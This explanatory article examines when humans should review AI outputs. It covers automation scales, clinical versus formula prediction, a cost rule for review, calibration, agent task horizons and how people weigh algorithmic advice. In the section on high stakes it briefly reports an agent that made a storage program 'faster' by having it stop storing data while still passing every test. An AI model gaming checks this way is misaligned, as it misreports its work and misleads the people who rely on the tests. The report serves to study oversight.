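# When humans should stay in the loop: accuracy requirements and the acceptance of AI advice

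## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or make each decision in a partly automated process before that decision takes effect. The phrase comes from vehicle and machine engineering. Regulators, companies and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, finance, transport and government. Anyone who puts an AI into a workflow must decide which outputs a person checks, which go through unchecked, and which decisions a person makes. Researchers have studied part of this problem since the 1920s, when they began comparing expert judgment with simple formulas.

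### Four ways to run one workflow

Suppose a clinic receives 400 blood test results a day. It must file each one as normal, order a repeat test, or phone the patient at once. The clinic can divide this work between a doctor and an AI in four ways.

| Arrangement | How a result moves through the clinic | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The doctor reads the result and chooses the action | The result waits |
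| A person decides with AI advice | The doctor reads the result and the AI's suggestion, then chooses | The result waits |
| The AI decides and a person approves | The AI selects the action; the doctor confirms or changes it | The action waits |
| The AI decides alone | The AI files the result, orders the test or alerts the patient | The action takes effect |

The doctor is in the loop in every arrangement except the last. Even in that one, the clinic may ask a doctor to watch the AI's actions on a screen and cancel any that look wrong. That doctor is "on the loop", which means the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

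A doctor who receives AI advice still forms a judgment, which the advice may change slightly, completely or not at all. Delegation means handing over the task itself, often before anyone has seen the AI's answer to the case. People may treat advice and delegation differently. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people are attached to their own intuitive judgments and can follow them even while recognizing that another judgment is more likely to be correct. A doctor's stated opinion of an AI is therefore a poor guide to how much its advice will change that doctor's judgment.

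The best arrangement for a task depends heavily on its stakes, meaning how much is lost if an output is wrong and nobody catches it. A very high potassium level can stop the heart, so the stakes of misfiling that result are high. They are low for a routine cholesterol reading that the clinic will repeat next year.

The accuracy requirement is the highest error rate acceptable for the task. Suppose the clinic will accept no more than one misfiled result in a five-day week. At 400 results a day, that is one error in 2,000, or 0.05 percent. An AI that errs once in 500 cases would fall well short, though it might be more than accurate enough to sort the clinic's invoices. High stakes make the requirement stricter, and so does high volume, because the same error rate produces more errors across more cases.

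### Why the phrase is vague

"Human in the loop" can mean much less than a duty to approve. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level", which they consider practically meaningless. They trace the metaphor to remote control, where information travels from a machine's sensors to an operator and instructions travel back to its motors, forming a loop. A decision about a patient or a loan applicant usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, a colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives information and normally need not act on it. A vendor could use the same words for a doctor who signs every result and for one who gets a copy.

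Wilson and colleagues would rather have designers specify the arrangement: whether the AI's suggestion comes before or after the person's own judgment, whether the system acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction, what the person can see, and whether stepping in changes anything. A definition based on what happens when the person does nothing addresses much of their criticism. But a doctor who signs 400 results without reading them is still formally in the loop under that definition, so meeting it doesn't show that the approval is worth anything.

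Programmers who work with coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) use "loop" differently, to mean the cycle in which the agent works, checks the result and continues. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) classified fifty loop designs from a public catalogue by their main method of checking. Thirty-five relied on fixed tests or rules that run without a person, and one relied on a human checkpoint. In this usage, the person typically designs the loop and then stays out of it, although one catalogue cannot show how common such designs are.

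### Scales of automation

A widely cited ten-level scale for dividing control between a person and a computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including semiautonomous ones that a person supervises. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At higher levels it offers options, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At the next level, where the person moves from being in the loop to being on it, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person.

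A single scale assigns one level of automation to a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The clinic could let software collect every result and compare it with the patient's history, leave the choice of action to the doctor, and let the software send the message. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

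Such scales entered official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design guidance, lists levels from high to low. Some in the field do not accept the scales as a guide to design. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, question whether they predict anything useful about highly automated systems. The scales can still describe who does what, but only comparing results can show whether that division of work produces good decisions.

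### The formula and the expert

The earliest comparisons were between a person deciding alone and an algorithm deciding alone. "Algorithm" here means any mechanical procedure that produces a forecast or decision, from adding up a few numbers to running a modern AI model.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this line of research back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

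In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the 20 or so existing comparisons of this kind in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical" for predictions in which an expert weighed the evidence using judgment, and "statistical" for those in which a formula did. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but Grove and Meehl recount that after later work corrected it, the formula had matched or beaten the experts in every study. In several studies the experts had more information than the formula. In one from 1943, college counselors predicted students' grades from an interview and a thick file of test scores and background facts. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record did about as well for women and better for men.

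The formulas did not need careful tuning. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared how well different methods predicted the ratings that professors later gave to psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He scored each method by its correlation with the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgments correlated .19. A formula that put test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college on a common scale and weighted them equally correlated .48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the size of that gap is uncertain. A larger study in Illinois had a similar result. In that study, 80 judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures per student. Their average correlation was .33, compared with .60 for the equal-weight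 formula, and no judge beat the formula.

Dawes argues that such a crude method wins because experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

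People have to choose the right measures for a formula and know which direction each should count, but the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Suppose two unrelated measures each correlate .30 with the outcome. Once both are standardized, their plain sum correlates .60/√2, or about .42, with the outcome, because each measure carries some signal and adding them cancels part of the noise. Now suppose one analyst combines two unrelated, standardized measures as X + 2Y and another uses 2X + Y. Each sum has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the sums correlate 4/5, or .80, even though the analysts disagree about which measure should count double.

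*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the broadest test of the pattern. This meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinicians across studies of human health and behavior. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent, and the rest were close to ties. The type of task and the clinicians' experience did not change the overall result, but clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

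Grove and Meehl, who describe the same project, add that most of the studies gave the clinicians all the information the formula had and more, and that none gave the formula more than the clinicians. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as an unfair contest. But it covers only the first and last rows of the clinic's table. These comparisons do not test whether a formula that beats a doctor working alone would do better or worse once a doctor can overrule it.

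### Resistance, and three separate questions

Experts were slow to adopt the formulas. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although no clinician had been shown to do better. When he proposed a points system for allocating cuts to fellowships, colleagues told him that human judgment could not be systematized. They adopted such a system six months later, after finding that they could not defend cuts made by intuition. A dean who learned that the admissions formula correlated about .4 with later ratings, compared with .2 for the committee, replied that "twice nothing is nothing". The dean had a point, since neither method predicted much. But the school still had to choose its students, and the formula's limits were not a reason to rely on the committee, which predicted less accurately.

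Another common reply was that professionals use both methods, so there is nothing to argue about. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a dental school applicant whom the equation favors and the committee does not. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so one method must prevail. Likewise, anyone who adds a human reviewer to an AI has to decide in advance whose answer stands when the two differ.

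For decades the evidence that people distrusted formulas consisted mostly of stories like these. Logg and colleagues note that researchers who studied judgment accepted the idea well before anyone tested it. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, the marketing professor Berkeley Dietvorst says that Dawes's papers drew him to the subject as a doctoral student. Algorithms consistently outperformed human judgment, yet people still didn't use them, and he saw that nobody was studying why.

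Three different questions are mixed together in that gap between evidence and behavior. The first is what people prefer, as shown by what they choose, or say they would choose, when offered both a human and an algorithm. The second is which arrangement is most accurate, as measured by comparing each one's decisions with what turns out to be true. The third is whether human involvement is worth paying for, which depends on what the person's time costs and what losses the person prevents.

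Whether a human improves accuracy, whether people prefer a human, and whether a human is worth the cost are separate questions. Patients might prefer a doctor who is less accurate than the software, and a doctor's review might improve accuracy by too little to justify its cost. Grove and Meehl's figures show that either the human or the formula can be cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But in the mid-1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the same test, which comes to $5 to $20. The clinician was therefore the better value if the two were equally accurate.

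Researchers use three terms for the ways people respond to algorithms. Algorithm aversion is choosing a human over an algorithm known to perform better. Some researchers use the term for any preference for humans, although the 2015 experiments that popularized it involved people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. The same doctor can show both aversion and automation bias, by refusing to let a more accurate program sort routine results and then accepting its mistaken advice on an urgent one.

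## When checking an AI's output is worth its cost

A reviewer costs money, catches some of an AI's mistakes and adds a few new ones. A short calculation comparing these effects can show whether the review is worth paying for. The example is again the clinic that receives 400 blood test results a day, but this time an AI files the results and a doctor may check them.

### The cost rule

Let p be the AI's error rate, L the stakes, measured as the money lost when nobody catches an error, and r the cost of each review. The reviewer catches an error with probability d and turns a correct output into a wrong one with probability f. An error the reviewer introduces also costs L.

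Without review, the expected loss per output is pL. With review, an AI error survives with probability p(1 − d), and the reviewer introduces an error with probability (1 − p)f. The expected loss is then [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f]L, plus the fee r. Comparing the two, review pays when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > r

Here p·d·L is the loss the reviewer prevents and (1 − p)·f·L is the loss the reviewer causes.

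Suppose the AI misfiles 2 percent of results, and each misfiled result causes an average loss of L dollars. A doctor who reviews every result catches 60 percent of those errors but wrongly changes 0.5 percent of the correct results. Each review takes about a minute, which costs $2 at $120 an hour. Review then prevents a loss of 0.012L per result and causes a loss of 0.0049L, for a net saving of 0.0071L. This saving exceeds the $2 cost when L is above about $282. Missing a dangerous potassium level costs far more than that, while misfiling a routine cholesterol reading might cost less.

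As the AI improves, a doctor's review can go from helping to harming even if the doctor's work stays exactly the same. Suppose the vendor reduces the AI's error rate to 0.5 percent and nothing else changes. The doctor now prevents a loss of 0.003L per result and causes one of almost 0.005L. Review does harm however high the stakes, because L multiplies both sides of the comparison. Higher stakes can justify the fee only if review prevents more loss than it causes. Even a free review helps only if p is greater than f/(d + f), which is 0.83 percent with these numbers.

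The result is very sensitive to f, which is easy to overlook. If the doctor never spoiled a correct result, reviewing the improved AI's output would be worth its cost once L exceeded $667. Reviewers differ in both d and f, so an organization has to measure both, for example by slipping cases with known answers into each reviewer's queue.

A review can be worthwhile and still leave the work below the accuracy requirement. The clinic will accept one misfiled result in 2,000, or 0.05 percent. With the original AI, the error rate after review is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, or 1.29 percent. This is lower than the 2 percent without review, but about 26 times the clinic's limit. This doctor could not meet the requirement even with a perfect AI, because the doctor would still introduce errors into 0.5 percent of the results. The clinic would need a more careful check, or would have to avoid using the AI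 for results where it cannot tolerate more errors.

### Reviewing only some cases

An average error rate hides large differences between cases. If the AI can estimate the chance that it is wrong about a particular result, the clinic can apply the rule case by case. Solving the inequality for p gives the selective version: review a case when

p > (r/L + f)/(d + f)

With the doctor's figures from above, the threshold falls as the stakes rise, but only to a point.

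| Loss from an uncaught error | Review when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100 | 4.1% |
| $1,000 | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 0.86% |
| Unlimited | 0.83% |

Suppose L is $1,000 and the original AI can sort its 400 daily results into 360 that it gets wrong 0.5 percent of the time and 40 that it gets wrong 15.5 percent of the time. Together they contain the same eight errors a day as before. If the doctor reviews everything, the clinic gains $2,040 a day after paying for the reviews, and 5.2 errors remain. If the doctor reviews only the 40 doubtful results, the clinic gains $3,471 and 4.4 errors remain. Selective review does better with a tenth of the work because the doctor can't wrongly change results that were almost certainly right. Some breast-screening trials similarly give low-risk scans fewer human readers.

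In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow considered the same idea for machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject an input whenever the chance of error is higher than the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The selective rule reduces to Chow's when the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), because the threshold is then r/L.

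Chow's reject option treats a rejection as a fixed cost, whoever handles the case next. Methods that learn to defer take that person's abilities into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to decide when to pass a case on, given how accurate and how biased the next decision-maker was. In the cost rule, d and f can then vary from case to case. Suppose the AI has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about each of two results, and L is $1,000. If the doctor would catch 60 percent of errors on one kind of result and only 5 percent on the other, the thresholds are 1.2 and 12.7 percent, so only the first result should go to the doctor. Sending the AI's hardest cases to a person is a mistake if the person finds them just as hard. But such a model needs records of the person's past decisions, which go out of date when the staff or the cases change. An AI that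 withholds its answer on hard cases may also change how people treat the answers it does give.

For AI agents, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes calling in a person when an action has a large financial or operational impact, when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, when a case falls outside the system's knowledge, or when regulations require it. The impact trigger corresponds to a high L and the confidence trigger to a high p. Using these two triggers separately can send people too many actions to review, since an action with a huge impact does not need this kind of reviewer if the AI is almost certain to be right.

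Cheng and Cheng also suggest adjusting the triggers over time. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organization may be able to automate them. But a high approval rate could mean either that the AI is rarely wrong or that the reviewer rarely notices its errors, and automation is appropriate only in the first case. The organization can find out which is true only by independently checking some of the approved cases.

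### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Selective review works only if the AI's estimates of its own errors are roughly right. An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 90 percent of the results it gives with 90 percent confidence should be right. To test this, researchers group outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

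Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. Suppose the 360 results that the clinic's AI labels as 0.5 percent risks are really wrong 3 percent of the time. The system doesn't send these results to the doctor because the AI rates them as safe, so almost 11 errors a day go unreviewed. At $1,000 an error, reviewing these results would save the clinic about $4,000 a day after costs. Underconfidence fills the doctor's queue with correct results, which wastes time and gives the doctor more chances to change a correct result to a wrong one.

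Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger image and text classifiers of the time, though more accurate than older ones, were often overconfident. Rescaling the confidence scores with a single number, fitted on separate data, removed much of the overconfidence. This correction works only while new cases resemble the ones used to fit it. If the clinic buys a new testing machine or starts treating a different group of patients, it has to test the calibration again.

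An AI's confidence scores need to separate likely errors from unlikely ones as well as be calibrated. An AI that gives every result a 2 percent chance of error is perfectly calibrated if it errs 2 percent of the time, but its scores can't be used to pick out the results that need a doctor. An AI can also be calibrated on average while being overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about another.

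Strict accuracy requirements also take a lot of testing to verify. If an AI makes no errors in n independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The clinic would need about 6,000 test results without a mistake to support the claim that its AI errs less than once in 2,000 cases. At 400 results a day, that would take 15 working days, and someone would have to establish the correct answer for each one.

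### Errors across many steps

Filing a blood test takes one decision, but an AI agent that investigates a billing dispute or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the outcome. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. For the whole job to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95 percent of the time, which is one error in 2,000 steps, the same rate the clinic requires for its blood tests.

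Checking every step may help only a little. Suppose a reviewer with the clinic doctor's figures checks all 20 steps, catching 60 percent of errors and spoiling 0.5 percent of correct steps. The chance that the whole job succeeds rises only from 82 to 84 percent, because the reviewer has 20 opportunities to spoil something. A single check of the finished work would raise it to 92 percent if it caught 60 percent of failed jobs and spoiled 0.5 percent of good ones. But a person may find it harder to spot an early mistake after 19 more steps, and by then the agent may have sent the money or deleted the files. The best places for a check are therefore just before steps that nobody can undo.

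The calculation assumes that any failure is final and that each step fails independently. Agents that detect and correct their own mistakes succeed more than 82 percent of the time. When failures share a cause, such as a tool the agent can't use correctly, they are concentrated in some jobs and absent from others.

### Task length and reliability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some idea of how much work people can hand over to AI agents at a given level of reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon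 measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the expert.

Someone who needs higher reliability has to choose shorter tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any required success rate s:

horizon at s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

In this formula, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

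METR's most recent results appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table uses 40 hours as the 50 percent horizon and applies the formula with two illustrative values of β.

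| Success rate required | Task length if β = 1 | Task length if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 2.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 15 seconds |

Requiring 99 percent reliability cuts a one-week horizon to less than half an hour on the steeper curve and to a few seconds on the flatter one. The last rows of the table are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50 and 80 percent.

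The horizons are imprecise. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Uncertainty in the human times adds to this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any model's exact horizon.

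Breaking work into shorter pieces does not always make it more reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Cutting a 30-minute task to 3 minutes may therefore improve reliability less than METR's formula predicts, while cutting a 5-hour task to 30 minutes should help considerably.

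METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse under holistic scoring. Figures from inside AI companies support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolated 80 percent horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

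Part of that gap comes from comparing the companies' agents with the very best model. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The comparison also uses projected horizons that METR never measured, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. Even so, by OpenAI's figures, its agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of about three hours but reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks people can delegate. Those figures correspond to a β of roughly 0.6, close to the flatter curve in the table.

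Error rates also vary greatly between kinds of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. If a review costs $100 and the reviewer is as good as the clinic's doctor, review would be worth its cost for the training-run checks once L exceeded about $820, and for the coding tasks once L exceeded about $220. General rankings can't replace these task-specific figures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

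### When high stakes favor a person

High stakes often come with conditions that make review more valuable than the simple rule implies, though the stakes themselves do not improve a bad review.

One is that nobody knows how accurate the AI is on unusual cases. The clinic might be confident that its improved AI errs 0.5 percent of the time overall but know almost nothing about its accuracy for patients taking a new drug. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the AI handles these patients as well as everyone else and a 10 percent chance that it gets 10 percent of their results wrong. The expected error rate for these patients is 1.45 percent, which is above the 1.2 percent threshold for a loss of $1,000, so the doctor should review their results even though the overall rate would not justify it. The clinic also learns from the early reviews which possibility is true.

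Tests can miss this kind of error completely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a program for storing and retrieving values. The agent made the program six times faster, and its measured error rate was zero because the program passed every correctness test. But the program had stopped storing anything. The test values were predictable, so the program could generate them again on request. Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps, between the written requirements and what people want, and between the test conditions and the real world. They argue that nobody can certify in advance that either gap is closed. For example, a manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid the first one.

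They conclude that people must keep authority over high-stakes judgments. Their argument supports involving a person who knows what the work is for and sees how it performs in use. It is weaker support for an approval step before release, because a reviewer with the same incomplete requirements and the same passing tests could easily miss the same fault. Krentsel and colleagues note that adding more AI reviewers does not remove the risk either if they all rely on the same incomplete information.

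Repeated errors are another reason to involve a person. Several doctors working separately tend to make different mistakes, while one AI can make the same mistake in every similar case. If the clinic's AI misreads the units from a new machine, it may misfile 50 results a day until someone notices. Catching one of those errors can prevent all the later ones, so the benefit of a catch is many times L. A doctor who catches 60 percent of errors and checks five of the faulty results has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. For repeated errors, regularly checking a sample from every source of results is nearly as good as checking every result and takes much less work.

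The strongest case for a person concerns harm that nobody can reverse. The cost rule assumes that a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the AI's. That holds if the doctor can replace the AI's answer with a wrong one. If the doctor can only pause an action and ask for a second test, a mistaken intervention might cost $20 for the delay. Writing C for that smaller cost, review pays when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C > r

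With the improved AI's error rate of 0.5 percent, the original rule never justified review, whatever the stakes, but under the revised rule, with C at $20, review is worth its cost once L exceeds about $700. For irreversible actions, an organization should therefore give its reviewer the power to stop the action and be more cautious about letting the reviewer substitute another one. However, holding back an urgent potassium alert, for example, could do as much harm as sending a wrong one, and in that case the original rule applies again.

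The rule also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. If a single large loss would ruin an organization, it has good reason to pay more than $10,000 to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance. This can justify a more expensive reviewer, but only if the reviewer makes the loss less likely.

### Testing a formal protocol against the rule

Organizations rarely estimate all five quantities before they automate a job. Some use scoring systems instead. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) present one from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, although it is not the bank's official policy. They argue that ordinary cost calculations cover processing time and error rates but miss slower damage, such as the loss of knowledge that experienced staff never wrote down. Their protocol puts a role through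 a series of checks and stops at the first one it fails.

| Check | Passes when | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15 percent | Keep the human role |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | Score is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Score is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | Score is below 0.70 | AI acts and a person supervises |
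| Loss of trust | Score is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risk scores | Average is below 0.60 | AI acts and a person supervises |

In the examples from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, the protocol recommends automating invoice entry and keeping people in charge of sorting urgent system failures. The examples are invented profiles of typical roles, and the laboratory's staff agreed on the weights and thresholds. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say a comparison with the outcomes of past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

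None of the protocol's 40 input fields records the AI's error rate, the share of errors a reviewer catches or the share of correct outputs a reviewer spoils. The cost of an error appears only as a category, from low to critical, within the score for unwritten knowledge. Moving from the lowest category to the highest adds about 0.16 to that score, far too little to fail the check alone. In the invoice example, making every error critical raises the knowledge score from 0 to 0.16 and the weighted average from 0.10 to about 0.15. The protocol still recommends full automation, whether the AI errs once in a million invoices or once in ten. Under the cost rule, an AI with a 2 percent error rate would need no reviewer if an error cost $50, but would clearly need one if an error cost $100,000.

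An organization could partly fix this by including expected losses from errors in the net-benefit check. The check allows for quality improvements if someone names and measures them, but its standard form includes only the current cost per case and the estimated cost with AI.

Regulation has a much larger effect. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the protocol calls for a supervisor. If the law did not require human oversight and nothing else changed, the score would be 0.68, just under the limit. The recommendation does not depend on whether the supervisor catches any bad loans, though it may be sound legal advice.

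The protocol similarly issues a warning about a long process when automated steps take up at least 80 percent of its working time, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in it. A process with five automated steps gets the same warning whether each step succeeds 90 percent or 99.99 percent of the time, although the whole process would succeed 59 percent of the time in the first case and 99.95 percent in the second. A required human check cancels the warning even if the person approves everything.

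The protocol does cover an important risk that the cost rule misses when applied only to today's figures. Staff who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to judge it, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that this risk grows every year. In the cost rule, this loss of skill lowers d. Suppose the clinic's doctor once caught 60 percent of the original AI's errors but catches only 40 percent after years of rarely reading results unaided. The stakes at which review starts to pay rise from $282 to $645, and the error rate below which review does harm rises from 0.83 to 1.23 percent.

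## How people weigh advice from AI

The cost rule takes the share of errors that a reviewer catches as given, but that share depends partly on how the reviewer responds to the AI's answer. A doctor who adopts every suggestion catches none of the AI's errors, while one who ignores every suggestion gets no benefit from an AI that is usually right. Researchers study where people fall between these extremes with the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person gives an answer, sees advice and then gives a final answer.

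### The weight of advice

Suppose a doctor at the clinic expects 40 patients to need a repeat test next week. The AI predicts 60, and the doctor's final answer is 47. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the doctor moved:

(final − first) / (advice − first) = (47 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.35

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it. Logg and colleagues, following earlier researchers, count overshooting as 1 and moving away as 0.

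People underweight advice from any source. In the earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people moved on average only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward another person's answer. If the two people are equally accurate, it is usually best to move halfway.

People who move only about a third of the way toward advice lose little accuracy when the advisor is as accurate as they are, but a lot when the advisor is a much more accurate AI. If the errors of the person and the advisor are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to put on the advice is S/(S + A), where S is the person's average squared error and A is the advisor's. When the two are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 cuts the person's squared error by 50 percent and a weight of 0.3 cuts it by 42 percent. If the advisor is an AI whose squared error is a quarter of the person's, the best weight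 is 0.8, which cuts the error by 80 percent, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49 percent.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two explanations for why people discount advice. They stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the discounting to confidence in the first answer combined with little trust in the advice. Most of this applies to human advisors as much as to machines, so a low weight on an AI's advice is not by itself evidence of algorithm aversion. A researcher also has to know how much weight the same people would give a human advisor.

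An average weight can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns that the average may hide a mixture of strategies. If 65 doctors ignore the AI and 35 adopt its answer, the average weight is 0.35, the same as if all 100 had moved 35% of the way toward that answer. The difference matters to the clinic because the 35 doctors who adopt the AI's answer would pass on every mistake it made.

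### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In their first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the advice came from other participants, and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it. The other experiments in the table used the same method.

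| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict the chart rank of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight again, with new participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In every comparison, people gave advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This effect, called algorithm appreciation, appeared even for dating, where one might expect people to prefer human advice. In the first experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm more weight, while older participants relied on it as much as younger ones. The extra weight made answers more accurate in that experiment because the advice was almost perfect. Labeling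 bad advice as coming from an algorithm would presumably have made people's answers worse.

Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that advice labeled as human would receive 0.14 more weight than advice labeled as algorithmic, but it received 0.12 less.

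The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. Before estimating, each person chose whose answer would determine the bonus. In one group, 88 percent chose a statistical model over another participant. In the other, 66 percent chose the model over themselves. Confidence in the model was nearly the same in both groups, but people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore ordinary attachment to one's own opinion.

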